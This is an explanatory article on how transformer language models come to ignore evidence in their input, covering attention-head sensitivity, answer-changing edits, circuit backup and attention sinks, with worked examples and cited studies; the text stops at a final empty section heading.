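# How transformer language models hallucinate by ignoring relevant input

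## What it means for a language model to ignore its input

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a document and a question, it produces an answer one fragment at a time. The answer is sometimes false or at odds with the document, yet reads as smoothly as a correct one. Researchers call such output hallucination. Much of it concerns facts the model never learned, but in some cases the input plainly states the needed fact and the model answers as if it were absent or different. Explaining how that can happen requires following a fact from the input to the answer through the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation.

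### Tokens, layers and attention heads

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a guess at which one comes next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a text of $n$ tokens is a product of next-token predictions, one for each token $t_i$ given all the tokens before it, written $t_{<i}$:

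$$P(\text{text})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

Between input and output lies a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the stack as a running sum. Each position in the text has its own vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it: first the outputs of several attention heads, then the output of a feed-forward layer. (Models also rescale the vector before each of these steps, which the formulas here leave out.)

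A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues relay a common interpretation of this as a memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second adds whatever training has associated with them. A feed-forward layer can't bring in information from another position; only attention heads can. If the word "Thursday" appears fifty tokens before the end of a question, information from it must pass through at least one attention head to reach the answer.

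A head at position $i$ computes a query vector from its own position, and a key vector and a value vector from each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$q_i=x_iW_Q,\qquad k_j=x_jW_K,\qquad v_j=x_jW_V$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and the model learns the three matrices $W$ in training. The head then scores each position by how well its key matches the query, converts the scores into weights, and averages the values:

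$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

The middle step, the softmax function, makes every attention weight $a_{ij}$ positive and makes the weights add up to 1. If a head gives the tokens "meeting", "on" and "Thursday" scores of 0, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.045, 0.045 and 0.91, so the weighted average is mostly the value vector of "Thursday". The divisor depends on $d_k$, the number of entries in each key vector. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it, long vectors give scores so large that the softmax barely responds to small changes, which slows training. One more matrix turns $o_i$ into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The original design had eight heads in each attention layer.

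After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, and a second softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Because that vector is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can write any token's score as a sum of contributions, one from each head, one from each feed-forward layer and one from the original token vector. So even if one head raises the score of "Thursday", other contributions may raise the score of "Tuesday".

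### Kinds of hallucination

Researchers define types of hallucination inconsistently. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counted any part of a summary that the source document does not support as hallucinated. It called a hallucination "intrinsic" if it misrepresented material from the document and "extrinsic" if it ignored the document. Bang, Ji and colleagues kept both terms in *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, but changed the definitions. There, intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the input, which includes statements that do not appear in it, and extrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the training data. A summary that adds material not found in its source can therefore be extrinsic under the 2020 definitions and intrinsic under the 2025 ones.

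Huang (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, avoids the clash by separating factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world or cannot be checked against it, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input or contradict themselves. In Huang's example of a faithfulness hallucination, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but a summary of the passage places it in the mountain ranges. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, notes that faithfulness errors and intrinsic errors largely overlap.

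A hallucination is plainly a failure to use the input only when it departs from that input. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The prompt didn't contain the date, so closer attention to it could not have produced the right one, though attention to the words "if you know" might have led the model to decline to answer.

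A model's answer can be true of the world and still be a hallucination with respect to its input. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, the real location, which contradicts the document.

An answer that contradicts the input does not prove that the model ignored it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has only one. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it may have used the word and still miscounted. Finding out whether it ignored the word requires changing the input and checking how the output changes.

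### The answer-changing edit

Suppose a language model's input is a note containing the sentence "The budget meeting is on Thursday", followed by a question asking which day the meeting is. The model answers Tuesday, and it gives the same answer when "Thursday" is replaced with "Monday".

"Thursday" and "Monday" are the evidence tokens, the tokens that the correct answer depends on. The swap is an answer-changing edit, which is a small change to the input that changes the correct answer. A model is insensitive to the evidence if its output stays the same, or nearly the same, after such an edit. The model would be just as insensitive if it had answered Thursday both times, though its first answer would have been right. A measure that counts only how often the old correct answer survives the edit would miss the model that answered Tuesday. The definition includes "nearly the same" because the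 output is a set of probabilities. If the edit cuts the probability of Tuesday from 90% to 55%, the printed answer stays the same even though the evidence has affected the output.

The idea predates current chatbots. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), experts made small changes to test items so that the correct label changed. The paper contrasts these with adversarial examples, in which the model's decision changes but the correct label does not.

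The test should include both relevant and irrelevant changes, because a model that altered its answer after every edit would pass the edit from Thursday to Monday. A good model changes its answer when the evidence changes and keeps it when only filler or wording changes. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers were both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to relevant ones. The researchers could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. Fixing one fault can worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed that defences that made digit classifiers stable against small distortions also made them miss changes that turned the image into a different digit. For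 language models, *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) named the two requirements controllability (following relevant context, even when it contradicts what the model learned in training) and robustness (ignoring irrelevant context).

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses four altered versions of each document. Applied to the note, they look like this:

| Change to the note | Example | Correct response |
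|---|---|---|
| Evidence edited | "The budget meeting is on Monday" | Monday |
| Evidence reworded | "Thursday is the day of the budget meeting" | Thursday |
| Filler added | An unrelated paragraph about parking | Thursday |
| Evidence removed | The sentence is gone | The note does not give the day |

In the first row, the edit has to change every mention that depends on the changed fact, so that the document supports only the new answer. If a later line in the note still contains "see you all Thursday", an unchanged answer isn't evidence that the model ignored the note. The original and edited documents should also be the same length, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the changed evidence with the effect of length.

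Models fail on filler more often than their averages suggest. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. They then computed the change for each question, $\Delta_i$, and averaged its absolute size,

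$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|,$$

so that gains and losses could not cancel. Corrected for sampling noise, that figure reached 4.9 points for GPT-5.5. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was 11.3 points, and the worst-hit tenth of questions lost 53.2 points on average. Which questions moved was close to unrelated from one model to the next.

This makes any single edit harder to interpret. Suppose the day in a note is changed from Thursday to Monday. If the model's answer changes the same way, that is good evidence of sensitivity, because Monday is the only answer the new note supports. If the answer goes from Tuesday to Friday, the note may have had an effect, or the model may just be unstable. We can only distinguish these by comparing the result with filler edits and repeated samples.

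### Cases that strain the definition

A model can give the correct answer without using the document at all. With a private meeting this can happen only by luck, but with public facts it is routine. In the runs that *Context or Knowledge* (2026) analyses, a model that reads a document giving Tokyo as the capital of France answers Tokyo, and a model that reads only about the capital of Canada answers Paris from memory. If the document had given Paris, the answer would have been Paris whether it came from the document or from memory. *SELD* (2026), a study of what gets lost when software shortens a model's input, compared a model's answers from a context containing the evidence with its answers from a version that no longer supported an answer. Among questions that the model answered correctly from the first and gave a usable answer to from the second, it repeated the correct answer in 18.3%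 to 22.4% of cases.

Under this definition, a model that would answer "Paris" whatever the document contained is insensitive, even if every answer it gives is true. This seems right, because insensitivity is a property of a pair of inputs, whereas hallucination is a property of one output. An insensitive model hallucinates when the document contradicts what it memorized. Editing the evidence is a stronger test than deleting it, because after a deletion the model can still get the same answer from memory or from another sentence in the document.

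In the opposite case, the answer is wrong but changes when the note changes. For example, the model might answer Friday when the note has Thursday, and Tuesday when it has Monday. Both answers are unfaithful to the note, but the note clearly affected them, so the model used the evidence incorrectly rather than ignoring it. Real errors of this sort tend to be subtler. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports that a model read that not all six sensors passed and concluded that some did, which does not follow because it's possible that none passed. A remedy that increased attention to the sentence would target the wrong fault.

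A model's answers can also change when only the wording of the prompt changes. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different prompts give a model about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Their main measure is the share of questions on which at least two prompt versions produce different answers. On Med-HALT, a medical multiple-choice test, they varied only the order of the options. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy stayed at about 35%, but its answer changed on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, and its answer changed on 31%.

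Each question also gets a self-consistency score, the probability that two randomly chosen prompt versions produce the same answer. Wrong answers to questions that score at least 0.8 are called "prompt-agnostic errors". Answers to questions that score lower count as random, even when the default prompt produces the right answer. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, were prompt-agnostic, while far more of those on Med-HALT were random.

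These figures come from older open models answering factual multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure how often models ignore a supplied document, but the same reasoning applies. A model that answers Tuesday however the question is worded looks stable, but it may have learned a false fact in training or be completely insensitive to the note. Changing the day in the note to Monday can separate these explanations, while rewording the question can't. Ganesh and colleagues found that four common hallucination detectors, which rely on a model's uncertainty, tracked whether its answers were consistent better than whether they were correct. Such detectors are likely to miss a model that is consistently and confidently wrong about the meeting.

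### Where surveys place this cause

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include ignored input among ten causes of hallucination, which they sort by stage. Three causes arise in the data (such as bias and poor quality), three in training (such as overfitting) and four at the time of use. The last group includes "contextual misalignment", their name for earlier input that a model ignores or misuses. Huang mentions two problems with attention. One is a limit of the architecture, where attention is spread more thinly as the text grows. The other is a fault during generation, where models give more weight to nearby words than to the supplied context.

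The best-developed rival explanation does not involve the attention mechanism. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to a body of text will produce errors at a rate tied to how badly it can tell valid statements from invalid ones, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of arbitrary facts of some kind, such as birthdays, appear exactly once in the training data, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of all such facts wrong before any further training. They argue that later training does not remove these errors because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Their analysis does not depend on the transformer, though they allow that a particular architecture can add other errors. In the Thursday note example, the model needs no stored fact about the meeting, so an error added by the architecture is a natural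 explanation to consider.

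## Three ways an attention head can stop responding

If we change "Thursday" to "Monday" in the note about the budget meeting, we can use the formulas for a head's weights and output to work out how much the output changes, and under what conditions it does not change at all.

### The response to a changed token

Take one head at one position, and drop the index $i$ for that position. The head has the query $q$ and the output $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$. Now let the vector of an earlier token, $x_j$, change by a small amount $\delta x_j$. The token's value, key and score all change with it:

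$$\delta v_j=\delta x_jW_V,\qquad \delta k_j=\delta x_jW_K,\qquad \delta s_j=\frac{q\cdot\delta k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

If the weights stayed as they were, the output would move by $a_j\,\delta v_j$: the head would pass on new content from the same place. But the new score also shifts the weights. They must still add up to 1, so a gain for token $j$ is a loss for every other token $m$:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j}=a_j(1-a_j),\qquad \frac{\partial a_m}{\partial s_j}=-a_ja_m$$

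Multiplying each of these rates by the value of its token and adding them up gives $a_jv_j-a_j\sum_m a_mv_m$, which is $a_j(v_j-o)$. The full response is therefore

$$\delta o\approx\underbrace{a_j\,\delta v_j}_{\text{content}}+\underbrace{a_j\,\delta s_j\,(v_j-o)}_{\text{routing}}$$

or, as a matrix that multiplies $\delta x_j$,

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_j}=a_j\left[W_V+\frac{W_K\,q^{\top}(v_j-o)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right]$$

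*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) was the first paper to derive this matrix in closed form. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the same split for a kind of attention that mixes the outputs of earlier layers instead of tokens. Because the routing term contains the factor $v_j-o$, shifting weight towards a token doesn't change the head's output if the head already outputs that token's value.

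"Thursday" and "Monday" are both weekdays in the same sentence, so a head used to find the day of the meeting would probably score them about the same, and most of its response to the edit would come from changed content. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how much of an effect depends on changed routing in six models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They ran pairs of inputs with different correct next words and copied the vector at one position and layer from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. They then repeated the copy with all later attention weights frozen at their original values. Summed over 18,221 combinations of position and layer, 0.90 of the effect remained with attention frozen, so changed routing accounted for about a tenth. Many of the pairs differ by a word or two in a fixed sentence template, which tends to increase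 the share due to content. An edit that moved the answer to a different sentence would presumably depend more on routing.

### The response to a changed question

If the user asks for the room instead of the day, the query changes and every score moves at once, by $\delta s_j=\delta q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. Adding up the routing terms of all tokens gives

$$\delta o\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\;\delta q\,\sum_j a_j\,(k_j-\bar k)^{\top}(v_j-o),\qquad \bar k=\sum_j a_jk_j$$

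Subtracting the average key $\bar k$ from each key leaves the sum unchanged, because the weighted differences $a_j(v_j-o)$ add up to zero. This shows that the sum is the covariance of keys and values, with the attention weights as probabilities. A head can respond to a new question only if tokens with different keys also have different values. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) derive the same expression, without the $\sqrt{d_k}$, in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*.

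A head also attends to its own position, so changing the token there changes the query, key and value, and the effects of these changes add up. This also happens in later layers, where an edit to one word has usually altered the vectors at several positions.

### When the response vanishes

Both terms in the response to a changed token contain the attention weight $a_j$. When that weight is near zero, changing the token has almost no effect on the head's output, however well the token's value encodes the day.

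An attention head stops responding to a changed query if all the weight is on one position, all the keys are equal, or all the values are equal. Each condition makes the covariance between keys and values zero. The covariance can also happen to be zero when keys and values both vary but in unrelated ways. Editing the evidence has very different effects under the three conditions.

When a head puts all its weight on one position, its response to an edit depends on which position that is. Menary and colleagues prove that small changes in queries and keys don't affect such a head's output, but any change in the selected token's value passes through in full. A head locked onto "Thursday" would therefore register the edit to "Monday" but not a slight change to the question. Neither change would affect a head locked onto the first token of the text, where attention often concentrates.

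In key collapse, all the keys are equal, so each of $n$ tokens gets the same score and a weight of $1/n$ whatever the query. The head then outputs the average of the values, which still depends on the content. Replacing "Thursday" with "Monday" changes that token's value by $\delta v_j$ and the average by $\delta v_j/n$. But the head loses the link between a fact and its place in the text. Suppose the note puts the budget meeting on Thursday and a staff meeting on Monday, and an edit swaps the two days. If each value depends only on its word, the average stays the same, although the correct answer has changed.

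Equal weights can come from a zero query as well as from key collapse, so they aren't enough to identify key collapse. When the query is zero, the head behaves in the opposite way to one with collapsed keys. Changes to the keys have no effect, while a small change to the query can have a large one. Kim and colleagues used this case to prove that the strength of attention's response has no upper limit. They set the vector at the head's own position to zero, which makes the weights equal, and showed that the response to a change in that vector grows with the variance of the other tokens' vectors, which can be arbitrarily large.

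Equal values are the worst case. If every token has the same value $v$, the output is $v$ whatever the weights are, since the weights add up to 1. Routing then has no effect, even if the query and keys work correctly. The edit can still change the output if it gives one token a value that differs from the rest. Full value collapse rules that out too, because "Monday" gets the same value as "Thursday" and every other token.

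### A worked example

Consider a head that reads three tokens: the first token of the text, the evidence and a filler word. Their scores are 6, 2 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each value be a single number: 0 for the first token and the filler, and for the evidence +1 if the day is Thursday and −1 if it is Monday. The weight on the evidence is

$$a=\frac{e^{2}}{e^{6}+e^{2}+e^{0}}=\frac{7.39}{411.8}\approx0.018$$

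Changing the day flips the value from +1 to −1. If the scores stay the same, the output moves by $2\times0.018=0.036$. Other scores give other results:

| Scores (first token, evidence, filler) | Weight on the evidence | Movement of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 0.787 | 1.57 |
| Equal, three tokens | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| Equal, a thousand tokens | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Any, if both days have the same value | Any | 0 |

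The head's matching works equally well in the top two rows, where the evidence gets 7.4 times the weight of the filler. The rows differ only in the score of the first token, which takes 98% of the weight in the top row.

The effect of a movement of 0.036 on the answer depends on how the later steps of the model scale it. Suppose any change in the head's output changes the gap between the final scores of "Thursday" and "Monday" by 10 times as much. A movement of 0.036 then changes the odds between the two words by a factor of 1.4, which would rarely change the answer, while a movement of 1.57 changes them by a factor of more than six million.

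Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, give a simple limit on routing. If the largest weight is $a_{(1)}$ and the next largest is $a_{(2)}$, a small change in the scores can change the weights by at most

$$a_{(1)}\left(1-a_{(1)}+a_{(2)}\right)$$

times the size of the change. This limit peaks at one half, when two tokens share all the weight equally. It falls towards zero when one token takes everything, and also when many tokens share the weight evenly. For the top four rows of the table it comes to about 0.038, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.001. In a large vision transformer, an image model that uses the same attention formula, the limit differed from the exact figure by 3.5% on average.

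A limit of this kind covers the most damaging small change to the scores, but it doesn't show how a head treats one particular token. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) ran text extracts through the older language models BERT and GPT-2 and measured the worst-case response of whole attention layers to small changes anywhere in the input. This response grew roughly with the fourth root of the text's length, so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long. As a text gets longer, a layer can become more sensitive to the worst-case change while any single token, such as "Thursday", counts for less.

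The same factors also govern training. Training adjusts each score according to how the loss, the measure of the model's error, would respond. If $u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,u\cdot(v_j-o)$$

Evidence with a weight of 0.018 therefore gets only a small gradient towards a higher score, however useful its value would be. If all values are equal, the gradient is zero for every score. Yudin and colleagues likewise find that the gradients for the query and key matrices can fade both when attention is concentrated on one position and when it is spread evenly, though the gradient for the value matrix need not. So when a head ignores a token in one input, a training step on that input does little to correct it. Other examples, on which the head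 does attend to the relevant token, may still change the same matrices.

### Where the derivative misleads

All of this assumes small changes, and replacing one word with another is often a large one. When only one key changes, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note, the weight on its token follows an S-shaped curve:

$$a_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j-c)}},\qquad c=\log\sum_{m\ne j}e^{s_m}$$

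The curve is almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. In the worked example, the evidence starts near the bottom, where the slope is only 0.0176. If an edit raises its score from 2 to 8, extrapolating that slope predicts a weight of about 0.12, but the true weight is 0.88. Most of a head's attention can therefore shift to the evidence after one edit, even if its derivative makes it look unresponsive.

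Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a token with a small weight $\alpha$ begins to dominate once an edit raises its score by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. That is 4 for a weight of 0.018 and about 14 for a weight of one in a million. Because this threshold grows slowly as the weight shrinks, an edit may still make a token with a negligible weight dominate. But the edit has to change the part of the vector that the key matrix reads, and changing the day alone may leave the score unchanged.

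This error matters because researchers use derivatives to find the components behind a behaviour. Patching components one at a time is exact but needs a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. Kramár and colleagues compared its estimates with the true effects in the model Pythia-12B and found that it badly underestimated the effects of many important queries and keys, many of which caused large changes in attention weights. They removed many of these underestimates by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the derivative only for the steps after it.

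Attention can also jump to the wrong token. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token barely changes under small disturbances until another token's score becomes higher, and then it switches. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. They trained a small transformer to add numbers, then applied random noise to the lengths of its query and key vectors. At a noise level of 11%, 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns switched to another token. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at 7.5% and 5.5%. Most focused heads therefore stayed on the same token. Noise of around 1% hurt accuracy mainly through heads with more spread-out attention, though Menary and colleagues caution that these heads may simply matter more to the model.

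The derivation also leaves out the rescaling of each vector before it reaches the head. In the common version called RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by its length. Castin and colleagues point out that this places every vector on a sphere, so an edit that only stretched a token's vector would have no effect on the head. Rescaling can also create a response where the formulas predict none. A token's vector holds many kinds of information, and Menary and colleagues argue that changing one kind alters the vector's length and therefore rescales the others. An edit to information the head doesn't use can therefore still change its scores.

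### From one head to the whole model

An edit can change the output of every head in a layer. If $W_O^{(h)}$ is the output matrix of head $h$, the residual stream at the reading position changes by

$$\delta x_i'=\delta x_i+\sum_h \delta o_i^{(h)}\,W_O^{(h)}$$

The sum can be nonzero even when one of its terms is zero. The term $\delta x_i$ is the change already present at the position before the layer. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines a small transformer in which this term alone recovered 0.469 of the distinction between two inputs. A layer with sharply focused attention supplied the rest, and a layer with diffuse attention added nothing. Those inputs differed in their last token, which is where the model makes its prediction. "Thursday" comes earlier in the note, so $\delta x_i$ is zero at the answer's position until a head carries the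 change there.

That head doesn't have to read "Thursday" from the final position. An earlier layer can copy the day to a later word, and another head can pick it up there. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers. It reads a short film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and completes a verdict. In layer 2, replacing the vector at either of the two opinion words with one from a negative review moved the verdict about half as far as replacing the whole layer. By layer 10, replacing the vector at "cherished" had only 9% of the full effect, because the sentiment had moved towards the last word. A head in layer 12 can therefore give "cherished" no weight and miss little, so low attention to the relevant words in a late layer is weak evidence that the model has missed them.

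Other heads can also take over. In a long-studied task, GPT-2 Small reads a prompt that mentions two people and must name the one who receives something. Certain heads copy that name to the end of the prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that switching off (ablating) the main heads raised one backup head's direct contribution to the correct name, measured against the other name, from +0.07 to +0.21. A randomly chosen head's contribution stayed near zero.

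The output can also recover without the evidence taking a new route. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the one under study. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then reduced that signal in steps instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to it, and 52 of those opposed it. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the model's output falls by less than the neuron's own contribution would suggest.

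A backup head that reads the name keeps the model responsive to edits to it. When a counterweight head suppresses copied words less, the loss only looks smaller, because no new head has read the evidence. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both effects in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from distant parts of the input, one after another. The backup heads' net response grew with each removal, while the counterweight heads gradually stopped suppressing copied words.

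A model as a whole is insensitive to an earlier token only if every path from that token fails to carry its influence, or if the effects cancel later in the model. Kramár and colleagues found such cancellation for two neurons, whose direct effects on the output were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects because other paths through the model undid most of what they contributed. Whether a single head responds to a token therefore doesn't establish whether the whole model does.

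## Attention that rests on the first token

In the worked example, the first token received 0.98 of the attention weight and the evidence received 0.018. Heads in real models often show a similar pattern. An attention sink is a position, often the first token, that receives a large attention weight whatever the text contains. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured the pattern in three sizes of Llama 3.1 over 170 prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46% of heads put more than 0.8 of their weight on the first token on average. The share was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model, which has 16,128 heads.

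The first token of the budget note is either "The" or a special marker that software places before every text, and neither gives the day of the meeting. A sink could therefore explain why a model misses the day, depending on where the head would otherwise have put that attention weight.

### How sinks came to light

Researchers had seen the pattern by 2019 in older models such as BERT, under names like "null attention" and "no-op". Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted chatbots to run on endless text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the store grows with the text. The obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent keys and values.

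They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping only the latest 1,024 in the store. The model broke down once the first tokens had dropped out. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing among, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered.

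Removing a sink does damage because the sink supplies most of the softmax denominator, and every other weight grows without it. If the head in the worked example lost its first token, the weight on the evidence would rise from 0.018 to 0.88, and the weight on the filler from 0.002 to 0.12. This would improve a head that should have fetched the evidence, but it would make a head that had nothing to fetch add unwanted content to the residual stream. The collapse in Llama-2-13B suggests that much of the weight on the first tokens served to limit attention to other tokens.

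Which token becomes the attention sink depends on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a fixed marker at the start of every text. When they left the marker out at test time, the sinks vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker formed sinks on whichever token came first.

### Why softmax invites a sink

Because softmax weights must add up to 1, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no key in the text matches the query. The simplest way for it to add almost nothing, which is called a no-op, is to put nearly all its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. Xiao and colleagues argue that the first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, whereas a token in the middle of the text is visible only to the tokens after it.

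Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a further reason in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value and varies more than the outputs of later tokens, which average several. In Llama-2-7B, a few neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond strongly to this difference and make a few entries of the first token's vector very large. Those entries then dominate the attention scores. To test this, they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a sink too. Lengthening its output vector alone didn't have this effect.

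GPT-2 produces the same result through a different mechanism. Its heads add a fixed vector, a bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, showed that the key at the first position lines up with this bias in most of the deeper layers, which raises that position's score by the same amount for every query. The increase comes from the signal that marks a token's position. When they replaced the first position's signal with the second's, the average weight on the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.017. Erasing the token's own content left the weight at 0.561. Many other models lack some part of this circuit and still have sinks, so a fix designed for GPT-2 may not work on them.

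### Heads that switch on and off

An attention sink can let a head make almost no update when the pattern it responds to is absent. Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

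Some heads attend mainly to the first token on one kind of text but not on another. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) discusses a head in Llama 2 7B that Guo and colleagues documented in 2024. Its attention is spread across many tokens on GitHub code but concentrates on the first token on Wikipedia prose. A researcher who tested the model only on prose would have wrongly concluded that the head was inactive.

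### The necessity theorem

Ran-Milo turned this on-off behaviour into a task simple enough to analyse. Each sequence begins with a marker that carries no content. All later tokens carry random content, and one of them, at a random position $j$, also carries a flag that makes it the trigger. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at the trigger, leaving out the marker, and zero everywhere else:

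$$y_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j}x_k & \text{if } i=j\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The theorem concerns a model that consists of a single softmax head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the model's worst error is low enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the head gives the first token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every position except the trigger.

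The core of the proof uses only three tokens. Let $v(x)$ be the value of token $x$ after multiplication by the output matrix, and suppose the error never exceeds $\eta$.

At position 1, the head can attend only to the marker, so its output is the marker's value vector. The correct output is zero, so the length of that vector can be at most $\eta$.

At position 2, let the token be an ordinary one, $x$, with weight $a$. The marker contributes almost nothing, so the correct output of zero requires

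$$\|a\,v(x)\|\le 2\eta$$

Either $a$ is small, so the marker has nearly all the weight, or $v(x)$ is close to zero, so the token adds almost nothing to the head's output.

Now suppose the head erased the values of more than a negligible share of possible tokens. Two of these tokens, $z$ and $z'$, would then differ clearly in just one entry of their content. If each in turn sits between the marker and a trigger $t$, the correct outputs at the trigger are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which differ by $(z-z')/2$. But because $v(z)$ and $v(z')$ are erased, both of the head's outputs are almost exactly multiples of $v(t)$. For a suitable choice of entry, the correct outputs differ in a direction that isn't parallel to $v(t)$, so the head must get at least one of them wrong, which contradicts the assumption of low error.

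The argument works because a head uses the same value matrix at every position. The matrix can't erase a token's content when the head is off and keep it when the head is on, so only the attention weights can switch the head on or off.

The guarantee is weaker with several layers. If the trigger isn't the second token, at least one layer must put nearly all the weight on the first token from at least one position other than the first token and the trigger. The theorem doesn't identify the layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, Ran-Milo found one head in the last layer with almost no weight on the first token, while other heads had strong sinks.

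ReLU attention avoids the problem by replacing the softmax with $\max(0,s_{ij})$, divided by the number of earlier positions so that the head can still compute an average. These weights don't have to add up to 1. When no score is positive, every weight is zero and so is the output. Ran-Milo constructed a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no weight on the first token. Trained ReLU models also reached accuracy comparable to that of softmax models without forming sinks.

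Letting the attention weights add up to less than 1 doesn't always stop a model from relying on the first token. Xiao and colleagues trained a small language model with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, which acts like a permanent token with a key and value of zero. The model had evidently still learned to rely on the first token, because its perplexity rose to 29,214 when they dropped the first tokens' stored keys and values, and fell to 19.90 when they kept those of just one.

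The theorem shows that a softmax head that must sometimes be inactive needs an attention sink at those times. It doesn't address whether a trained head is inactive on the right inputs. A model may be insensitive because its heads failed to detect their trigger in the note.

### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

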